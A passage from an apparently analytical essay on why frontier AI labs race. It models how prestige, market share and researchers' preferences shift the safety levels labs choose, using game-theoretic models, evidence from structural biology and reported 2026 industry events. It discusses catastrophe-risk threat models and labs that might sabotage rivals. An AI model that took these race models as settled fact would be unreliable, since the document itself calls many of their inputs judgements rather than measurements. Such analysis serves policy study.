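A lab or state cares about prestige if it wants people to regard it as the best or remember it as the first. It can quickly lose the top rank to a rival, but it keeps the credit for being first even after others catch up. The people it wants to impress may be scientists, customers, the public or, for a state, other governments.

A developer that wants prestige is worse off when a rival succeeds, even if it loses no revenue, so the desire for prestige raises enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' three-lab example, where no lab knows its own capability or its rivals', each lab chooses a safety level of 1/(3e), where e is enmity. When e is 0.5, safety is 0.67. If the embarrassment of coming second adds 0.3 to each lab's enmity, e rises to 0.8, safety drops to 0.42, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 33% to 58%.

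Pride in winning reduces safety less than shame at losing does. Suppose the labs feel no shame, but the winner gets an extra 0.3 in pride if its AI works. Winning safely is now worth 1.3, and a rival's safe success is still worth 0.5. The model sets the value of winning at 1, so we divide both numbers by 1.3, which makes e about 0.62 and safety 0.54. Safety falls to 0.42 only if pride is worth 1.5, more than everything else the lab gets from a working AI.

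### Preferring a catastrophe to second place

Enough shame could push e above 1, but pride alone couldn't if the lab already placed some value on a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave out labs with e above 1, and extending their model to cover them takes more than putting a larger e into the formulas.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, the formula still holds in the three-lab example, and at e = 1.5 each lab chooses a safety level of 0.22. But each lab's expected payoff is zero, the same as if catastrophe were certain. At any higher e, the labs would prefer certain catastrophe to the race, but they have no way to act on that preference in the model.

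The formula is wrong when all labs know each other's capabilities. It sets the leader's safety equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 would choose 0.1 at e = 2. But the runner-up can't cut its safety below zero, so it can't overtake this leader if the leader's safety is 0.2 or less. The leader would therefore choose 0.2, as it would at e = 1.

An extended model would have to let the losers act, for example by sabotaging the winner's system or keeping quiet about a dangerous flaw in it. One test of whether a lab's e is below 1 is whether it would want to warn its rival about such a flaw, even if it hated losing. The modeller would also have to decide how a catastrophe affects prestige. Prestige seems more likely to push e above 1 for disasters that people survive, because if everyone dies, no one is left to think less of the loser.

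### Who accepts a common limit

*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) calls housing a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one, because comparison with others matters much more for housing. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most say they would rather have four weeks of holiday where others get six than two weeks where others get one.

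People overspend on positional goods because each purchase makes everyone else's look worse. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits for interviews. When they all do this, each has the same chance of getting the job as before but less money, so they might all welcome a limit on spending.

Safety rules can work the same way. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001), Frank and Sunstein point out that a worker who takes a safer job for less pay falls behind the neighbours in income, but not if a rule makes every worker accept the same trade. They concluded that American regulators who valued a statistical life at about $4 million should have used between $4.7 million and $7 million. By the same reasoning, a lab that wants prestige could refuse to pause alone yet sincerely support a limit on every lab.

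Kashdan and Klein call several of Frank's assumptions shaky, including that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. The AI version of the argument depends on a similar assumption, that labs care more about their rank in capability than in safety. That seems true now, but it could change.

An equal slowdown preserves the current ranking, but it may also take away the follower's chance to move up. Suppose lab A is ahead of lab B, each values finishing first at 10, and A has a 70% chance of finishing first if the race continues. A common limit would give each lab 2 in extra safety but freeze the order, so B would lose its 30% chance of finishing first, which is worth 3 to it.

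| Effect of the limit | Lab A (ahead) | Lab B (behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety | +2 | +2 |
| Change in the expected value of first place | +3 | −3 |
| Total | +5 | −1 |

A accepts and B refuses, although both want the safety the limit would bring. If the limit slowed both labs but left B's 30% chance unchanged, the middle row of the table would be zero and both would accept. A fixed ceiling on capability could reverse their answers, because A would have to stop there while B caught up. To predict whether labs that care about prestige would accept a slowdown, we need to know how it would change their chances of overtaking.

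Bargaining over rank is also harder than bargaining over money. The labs can't split first place, and a deal that makes both richer still leaves B second. A could pay B to stay second, since B needs at least 1 and A would pay up to 5. Frank thinks employees make bargains like this. The most productive people in a firm tend to earn less than they contribute and the least productive tend to earn more, as if the former were paying the latter to rank below them. But employees who hate ranking low can move to a firm where they would rank higher, while labs can't choose their rivals. A lab that took money to stay second would also draw attention to its rank. And if B valued winning at 30, it would want at least 7, which is more than A would pay.

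### Races for credit in science

Scientists also race for credit, and in structural biology outsiders can measure how careful they were. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this field, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks several measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so the scientists can't inflate them.

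In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project does better work but runs a greater risk that a rival publishes first. She hurries more if a rival is likely to be working on the same protein, or if the first team gets much more of the credit. Important proteins attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush their work most on the most important proteins.

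To test this, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. In a sample of about 16,000 structures from university and company labs, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The higher-ranked proteins were over 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

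Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecules, which predicts difficulty, shrank the gap by only about 10%. They also looked at about 4,000 structures from structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83% for university and company labs. Both kinds of lab did about equally good work on unimportant proteins, but as proteins became more important, quality fell less steeply in the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the quality gap and more than four months of the time difference to competition.

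The genomics groups were faster by more than a year on average, mostly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, so speed alone isn't a sign of carelessness. Unlike the genomics groups, the university and company labs sped up when the prize was bigger.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a rival was almost certainly working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, versus 17 months for those who imagined they were probably alone. The first group planned only 3.4% less checking, though people may not like to admit they would skip checks. Competition also shortened the planned time in every other field surveyed, from ecology to social psychology.

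Scientists can rush even when the winner doesn't take everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. This fits the AI model, in which three labs start cutting safety once e, which measures how bad losing is, passes 1/3, well before losing is as bad as a catastrophe.

We can't tell from the biology evidence how much scientists want glory for its own sake, because credit also brings them grants and promotions. The evidence does show that competing for credit makes people less careful, whatever they want the credit for. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which would not be possible after an AI catastrophe. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

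### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is closer to the subject but harder to interpret. The 340 people who finished it were recruited online and played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, while a single round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. The winner then risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of unsafe choices the winner had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

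After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two treatments. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, as we would expect if people hate trailing.

However, the pattern is fragile. In the most detailed analysis, it appears mainly after rounds in which both players were safe. Even there, the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance is 4.8% or 11.3%, depending on whether the analysis accounts for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

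Even a solid pattern wouldn't prove that players care about rank, because the prize gives them the same incentive. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, and you have played safe for four rounds and trail by half a step because your rival was unsafe once. Your rival plays safe in round five, and the race ends there. If you also play safe, you earn 4.6 units. If you play unsafe, you tie and get half the prize, for an expected payoff of about 49 units after accounting for a 12% chance of losing everything. Someone who cared only about money would take the risk. Someone too far behind to win would also play unsafe, because it pays more in every round and only winners can suffer the setback.

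Mistakes are another possible explanation. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and found that a model could recall the rules well but still be bad at tracking the race or working out its expected payoff. People may have the same trouble. A cleaner test of whether people care about rank would drop the prize and only announce the winner.

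### What AI companies have done

AI companies often behave as though they want to be seen as first, but most of this behaviour would also be good for business. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Drawing attention away from a rival is satisfying, but it also attracts customers. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second, and released a different version to the public. Meta evidently valued a high rank enough to risk embarrassment over how it got there, but it could have wanted the rank in order to attract users.

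A contest with nothing to sell gives clearer evidence of a prestige motive. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an AI system score 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after former medallists it had enlisted marked the answers. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, with marks from the official graders. Demis Hassabis said his company had held back because the organisers had asked labs to wait, while OpenAI said it had waited until the closing ceremony was over.

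Announcing a result in a school competition two days before a rival can't have been worth much in sales. The company that announced first also had its answers marked less independently, as we would expect from Hill and Stein's work. This is decent evidence that at least one lab cares about credit, but credit also impresses recruits and investors, and the lab may have wanted it for those reasons. A lab that rushes a press release also wouldn't necessarily rush a safety test.

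The words of OpenAI's founders give only limited evidence about whether they wanted prestige. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman clearly cared who came first, but he may have distrusted Google rather than wanted prestige. Both men also wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive, which suggests they wanted control at least as much as admiration.

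Prestige is a plausible motive, but nobody has measured its size. A modeller could reasonably run a race model with and without an extra 0.3 of enmity to see whether prestige changes the conclusion. In the three-lab example, the extra enmity makes a big difference.

### Prestige for being safe

Labs could also compete to be known as the most careful, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on their doing so. Frank's account of arms races explains how this could work. Countries overspend on weapons because they care more about being better armed than their rivals than they do about being richer than them. If they cared equally about both, the shame of being poorer would cancel the appeal of being better armed. Similarly, a lab that cared as much about its rank in safety as about its rank in capability would gain no prestige by sacrificing one for the other.

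In the three-lab example, let a be the public approval a lab gets for each unit of safety, on the scale where building a safe AI first is worth 1. In equilibrium, the gain from reducing safety must now equal the extra risk plus the lost approval, so es = 1/3 + a. If e = 0.8 and a = 0.2, approval raises safety from 0.42 back to 0.67, which cancels the effect of prestige for winning.

That assumes the public sees every cut in safety. If outsiders notice only a quarter of each cut, full approval has to be worth 0.8, nearly as much as winning, to have the same effect. Capability is fairly easy to see because anyone can try a released model, but much of the work on safety happens out of sight.

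Observers learn little about how careful a lab is from its clean record. Suppose a careless lab has a 5% chance of a visible accident each year and a careful one has a 1% chance. An observer who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either would be only 51% sure it was careful after a year without a visible accident. Observers could learn much more from evaluators embedded in the lab, provided those evaluators were free to publish unflattering results.

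Even with good information, rewarding labs for their safety rank is problematic, because a careless lab can rank first if its rivals are more careless. A lab that values being first also has a reason to keep its best safety methods to itself, since it loses that position if its rivals become equally safe. That would defeat Amodei's strategy, which needs other companies to copy those methods.

Credit for being first avoids this problem. A lab that is credited with inventing a safety practice looks better when its rivals adopt it, much as a scientist gains when others cite her work. This requires observers to know who introduced the practice and whether the labs that claim to follow it really do. But labs competing for that credit might, like the structural biologists, announce safety methods before checking them properly.

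## Market share

A lab that trades some of this year's profit for market share will charge less, give more away or release models sooner. It may still be acting in its owners' financial interest.

One reason a developer may want market share is lock-in. A business that has built its software around one company's models finds it expensive to switch, so the company can lose money on that customer now and charge more later. Users also show a developer where its models fail, which helps it improve the next one. If investors value a company by how fast its sales grow, an extra dollar of sales may raise more capital than an extra dollar of profit. The last reason is commitment. Rivals may sell less if they know a company is determined to sell more, so owners who care only about profit can gain by appointing a manager who cares about sales.

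### Paying managers to sell

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, work out the commitment case for two firms. Each firm has an owner who wants only profit and a manager who decides how much to sell. The owners first choose how to pay their managers, and the managers then compete, each knowing how the other is paid. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on commitment and credits John Vickers with a similar 1985 model.

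Let the market price be a minus the total quantity sold, and let each unit cost c to make.

1. Suppose both managers maximise profit. If the rival sells q₂, firm 1 does best by selling (a − c − q₂)/2. When both firms follow this rule, each sells (a − c)/3 and earns (a − c)²/9, or 0.111 of (a − c)².
2. An owner can instead reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so the manager behaves as if each unit cost less than c. Call the difference s. Firm 1 then sells (a − c + 2s₁ − s₂)/3, so a higher s₁ makes it sell more and makes its rival sell less.
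3. Firm 1's true profit is highest when s₁ = (a − c − s₂)/4. This is above zero even if the other owner rewards only profit, because the rival's retreat is worth more than the lower price costs.
4. The other owner reasons in the same way, so both choose s = (a − c)/5. Each firm now sells 2(a − c)/5 and earns 2(a − c)²/25, or 0.08 of (a − c)².

The table shows each firm's profit as a fraction of (a − c)², with A's profit first. Each owner must choose between rewarding profit alone and using the sales incentive from the last step.

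| | B rewards profit | B rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| A rewards profit | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| A rewards sales | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

The owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by rewarding sales whatever the other does, but when both do so, each earns 28% less than if neither had. So a share objective can be a sensible choice for each firm and still leave both worse off.

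Ritz found that General Motors and Ford both tied executives' bonuses partly to market share. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 a vehicle. Ritz also shows that rewarding market share hurts profits less than rewarding sales. A manager defending market share concedes less to an aggressive rival, so the rival's owner has less to gain from aggression.

The effect requires a small number of competitors, which AI has. Rivals must also know about the objective, and the ambitions of the people who run AI companies are well known. But the effect also depends on rivals backing off, which they may not do. If firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, Fershtman and Judd's result reverses. A firm known to keep its prices high encourages its rival to raise prices too, so owners pay their managers to hold back sales, and both firms earn more. Sklivas (1987) reached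 both results in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*.

AI labs compete on both capacity and price, since they order computing capacity years ahead and then set prices for what it produces. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Orders on that scale could plausibly discourage a rival from building as much. Commitment is a much poorer explanation for price cuts, because a rival can match them the same day.

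### A prize for arriving early

In Fershtman and Judd's model, firms can damage only each other's profits, whereas Gan's model combines a contest for commercial leadership with a danger that all the labs share. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A lab that devotes more to capability reaches the end of the period sooner, but this leaves safety researchers less time to learn, which increases the danger.

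A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs. Otherwise, each lab keeps its basic value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that much. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, from one in three if all three labs finish together to 55% if it finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together.

One more month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse, for a total of 2.75%. The delay also protects the other two labs, but the lab counts only a third of the total reduction in danger. It therefore accepts the delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule delayed all three labs together, their odds of winning would stay the same and the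 industry would count the whole reduction in danger, so a month's delay would be justified if it lowered the hazard by just 0.25%.

Racing labs depart from the common rule for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and part of the risk from each lab's speed falls on others, which is called the hazard externality. Gan removes each of these factors in turn.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
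|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, for an average of 44%. Whether competition for leadership causes most of the danger therefore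 depends on the version of the model.

One lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab drops to the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals fall only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. By the model's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize also falls from a third to about 1%, so a lab that wants to lead has very little reason to restrain itself.

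Extra safety work also reduces risk less than it might, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Immediate publication of every lab's findings would remove both forces, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance them all. But real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them.

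A lab that values leadership for its own sake would behave like one competing for a bigger prize. In the main version of the model, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Increasing that share from a quarter to three-quarters raises the labs' spending on capability from 8% to 95% and the risk from 49% to 81%.

### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are both inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and then sets how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the labs do that. The model can therefore be used to work out how decisive an early arrival would have to be to make labs go that fast, but not to predict how fast competition makes them go. If an early arrival were half as decisive, the race would take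 29 months and carry a 49% risk.

The 69 months is an output of the model, but it depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan fits that rate to another judgement from the same example. If the takeoff period is under about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is under about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. The general pattern depends less on the inputs than the exact figures do. When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first still closes between 69% and 96% of the gap.

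For a study of market share, the biggest omission is today's customers. Their payments don't enter the labs' payoffs, and labs choose one research share for the whole period. In reality, chips that are serving customers can't train the next model. A lab that badly needs users this year might keep more of its computing power for them and advance more slowly than Gan's labs do. Gan models only competition for future leadership, which can conflict with competition for present sales.

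### Customers who leave

Wanting market share can also make a lab more careful, because customers leave bad products. Suppose a lab's product has a fault that sometimes deletes customers' files. Fixing it would cost $100 million, and leaving it in would drive away business worth $60 million in profit. A lab that wants only profit leaves the fault in. A lab that values each customer at twice the profit they bring counts the loss as $120 million and fixes it.

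Now suppose the fault makes it easier for a stranger to attack a power grid. The expected damage is $10 billion, but almost none of it falls on the lab's customers. Customers worth $5 million to the lab would leave in protest. Neither lab fixes the fault unless a court or regulator makes it pay. A share objective strengthens the motive to prevent harms that customers can see and that fall on them, but adds almost nothing to the motive to prevent other harms. It adds least for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the lab would have no customers left to lose.

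Even when faults are visible, a lab loses customers over them only if a competitor offers a better product. If every lab skips the same test, none of them loses share by skipping it. Customers also leave when products are late, so a lab that wants market share will test for another month only if a bad release would lose it more customers than the delay.

Anthropic seems to take the commercial value of its reputation seriously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's S-1 filing lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business, alongside "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers have good reason to make such lists thorough, so the list is better evidence of what could hurt the company than of what the company wants.

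### Losses, price cuts and release dates

OpenAI is giving up current profit for some other goal. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted loss excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

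The losses don't prove that OpenAI sells below cost. Its spending rose by about $4.1 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. But spending includes research on models that it hasn't sold yet, so a company could report a loss like this even if it made money on every customer.

Price cuts are better evidence because we know which competitors they were aimed at. In June, The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering steep cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic. In July, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI was also targeting cheap Chinese models. On 30 July, five weeks after announcing its small model GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic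 cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

In September, both labs gave another explanation for lower prices, saying they were passing on savings from more efficient models (Nolan 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). That is surely part of the reason, but falling costs don't oblige a company to cut prices, and a seller without close rivals would have kept more of the savings. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune that the price war was reducing both labs' ability to profit from AI. None of this requires the labs to want market share, though, because two firms that want only profit will also undercut each other when their products are close substitutes.

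Free access looks more like an investment than it used to. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Sam Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the advertisements were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of the company's annualized revenue, but OpenAI would have had less reason to risk annoying users if it wanted them for their own sake.

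The release dates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show how closely the two labs watch each other. Between 26 June and 22 September 2026, they launched new models on at least six occasions. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other, days after both companies had called for a slowdown at the frontier. The new models were cheaper rather than much more capable, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had been through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far. The pace of releases is therefore good evidence that the labs are competing for customers, but rather weak evidence that their safety standards are falling.

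Anthropic's filing is more directly relevant to Gan's contest. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company plans to use AI to build better AI, says it will lose to its rivals if this fails, and won't slow frontier development on its own. Companies exaggerate dangers in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a firm that believed latecomers could easily catch up would have little reason to warn investors about losing to rivals.

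### An end or an investment?

Whether a lab wants market share for its own sake or for later profit affects which agreements it would accept. A lab that cares only about share loses nothing if all labs slow down equally and their shares stay the same. Like a lab that wants prestige, it might therefore support a common rule but refuse to slow down alone. A lab that wants share for later profit has more to lose from a common slowdown because it gives up growth in the whole market, as Fudenberg and Koh's profit-seeking firms do when they slow down together.

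The most useful fact would be how long customers stay. Suppose a lab loses $100 to win a customer, then earns $40 in each later year they stay. If 80% of customers stay each year, the lab can expect $160 back, ignoring interest. If 60% stay, it can expect $60. If a lab knowingly kept buying customers at the lower retention rate, it would be hard to call the spending an investment, unless the lab's investors were paying for growth. Kharazian observes that businesses are shifting towards cheaper models, which suggests that loyalty is limited, but the labs don't publish the retention figures needed to settle the question.

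If investors started rewarding profit instead of growth, it would be easier to tell whether a lab seeks market share to please them or for its own sake. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that both companies needed to show Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable before selling shares. Under that pressure, a lab that was chasing sales to please investors should raise its prices or stop serving its least profitable users. A lab that wants share for its own sake will resist doing either for as long as its funding allows. Similarly, a lab with a secure lead would raise its prices if it had been discounting to profit later, but would keep discounting if it simply wanted more customers.

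On present evidence, investment is the better guess for OpenAI. It has put advertisements in its most popular product, and its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in a single quarter. The people who decide when a model is ready may have different incentives from the company as a whole. American companies with publicly traded shares have to explain their executives' bonuses to shareholders, which is how Ritz could find out what General Motors paid its executives for. If an AI lab lists its shares in the United States, outsiders should likewise be able to check whether its executives earn more for sales, profit or safety.

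## Talent retention

Employees who are hard to replace can use pay to influence a lab's owners, much as owners use it to influence managers. A researcher with offers from several AI labs can accept less money from one whose goals she shares and demand more from one whose goals she dislikes. This gives even a lab that wants only profit a financial reason to consider what its researchers want.

### Workers who care what the work is for

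Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model this kind of bargain with schools, hospitals and charities in mind. An employer hires a worker for a project that succeeds with probability e, where e is the worker's effort. That effort costs the worker e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gets π and pays the worker a bonus b out of it. A motivated worker also gets satisfaction worth m from the success itself.

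1. The worker tries harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at e = b + m.
2. The employer expects to make (π − b)(b + m), less a fixed wage. This is highest when b = (π − m)/2.
3. The chance of success is then (π + m)/2.

If π = 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with m = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. A bidding war raises the bonus, but the motivated worker will still accept less from the original employer. If a rival whose mission means nothing to that worker offers a bonus of 0.5, the original employer can keep the worker with a bonus of 0.3.

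Workers can also influence the mission. Suppose an employer and a worker disagree about how religious a school should be, and each minds equally if the school departs from their ideal. An employer who can commit in advance does best by choosing the halfway point, because the worker then tries harder for a smaller bonus. Without that commitment, the employer will run the school as it prefers after hiring the worker, and a worker who expects this won't accept less pay. Besley and Ghatak think this danger is a reason for nonprofits to have trustees who protect the mission. It also gives a profit-seeking AI lab a reason to adopt safety policies that it can't easily reverse.

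Comparing salaries between scientists doesn't show whether they accept lower pay for more freedom to do science, because the ablest scientists get offers with both more money and more freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in a sample received. Offers with more freedom to do science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. An earlier version of the study, from 1999, estimated the discount at about 25%.

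Those biologists gave up money to do science, which doesn't show that researchers would give it up for safety. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to doing science is probably working on the most advanced models, and a researcher who wants that may dislike delays for safety testing.

### A profit-seeking lab with opinionated staff

Take the lab from the funding model, and let 1 − (s − 0.4)² now be its profit before wages. Its staff accept θ less in pay for each unit of safety, because they don't want to help cause a catastrophe. They also want φ more for each unit, because safety costs speed and they like being at the frontier. The lab therefore maximises

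1 − (s − 0.4)² + (θ − φ)s,

minus a fixed amount for basic wages. The best choice is s = 0.4 + (θ − φ)/2.

| θ | φ | Safety | Profit before wages | Change in wage bill, compared with s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.99 | −0.02 |

In the top row, the lab gives up 0.01 of profit before wages and saves 0.02 on pay, so its owners earn more. A lab with a mission would need patient investors to reach the same level of safety. An outsider who saw only the 0.5 could easily mistake one lab for the other. In the bottom row, the staff make the lab less careful than it would be if they cared only about money.

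These results assume that the lab bargains with each person separately, so that θ and φ are averages. Suppose instead that it pays everyone the same and needs all of them. If half the staff have a θ of 0.4 and the other half care only about money, the second half will insist on full pay however careful the lab is. The lab then saves nothing by being safer and stays at 0.4, although the average θ is 0.2.

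Researchers also choose where to work, and Besley and Ghatak find that workers who are free to move end up with employers who share their mission. Suppose θ − φ is 0.2 for half of researchers and −0.2 for the other half. If two labs each employ an even mix, both will choose a safety level of 0.4. If the researchers sort themselves by preference, one lab will choose 0.5 and the other 0.3. Average safety is the same, but in Polborn's model the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone, so the sorting makes a catastrophe more likely. Paying staff for meeting safety goals could encourage this sorting because, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, employees who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer companies that pay more and have fewer rules.

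### What researchers seem to want

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

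A value of θ for frontier labs is hard to estimate from these answers. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and people who fear AI may either avoid the labs or join them to make them safer. A worried researcher who distrusts rival labs may even want her own lab to hurry. The answers also don't show how much pay anyone would give up for more safety.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. But a safety team attracts people who worry about safety, so its members may be no more typical of a lab's staff than academics are.

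Recent job moves suggest that many leading researchers want other things. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded. She said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta had spent heavily on researchers for its superintelligence team, but several soon left, some for OpenAI.

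Leading researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical ideas. Weng's move to a lab with far more computing power fits this, but the moves from Google don't, because Google has plenty of chips. Shares in companies that were about to go public may explain those moves better. Safety researchers also need chips, so wanting computing power isn't quite the same as wanting speed.

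A lab's retention rate is ambiguous evidence, because employees may stay because they believe in the lab or because they would lose valuable shares by leaving early. Meta's experience suggests that money alone doesn't keep people for long, but it doesn't show which other motive does.

Money can also change who applies. According to Axios' source, Dario Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Modest pay discourages people who don't share a lab's mission. Once its shares seem likely to make employees rich, the lab loses that filter, and its average θ may fall as it grows. Competition for staff may have the same effect. Besley and Ghatak cite research showing that American nonprofit hospitals tied top managers' pay more closely to financial results as managed care spread and made their market more competitive. They suggest that for-profit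 employers had become more attractive to those managers.

A few researchers have shown they care a great deal about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. But such a small group may not outweigh everyone else. If 5% of a lab's staff have a θ of 2 and no interest in speed, while the other 95% have a φ of 0.2 and no interest in safety, the lab chooses a safety level of about 0.36.

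On this evidence, φ is probably larger than θ at most frontier labs, with Anthropic the most likely exception. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with Stern's method by collecting the competing offers that individual AI researchers receive and checking whether more careful labs can pay less.

### Know-how that leaves with people

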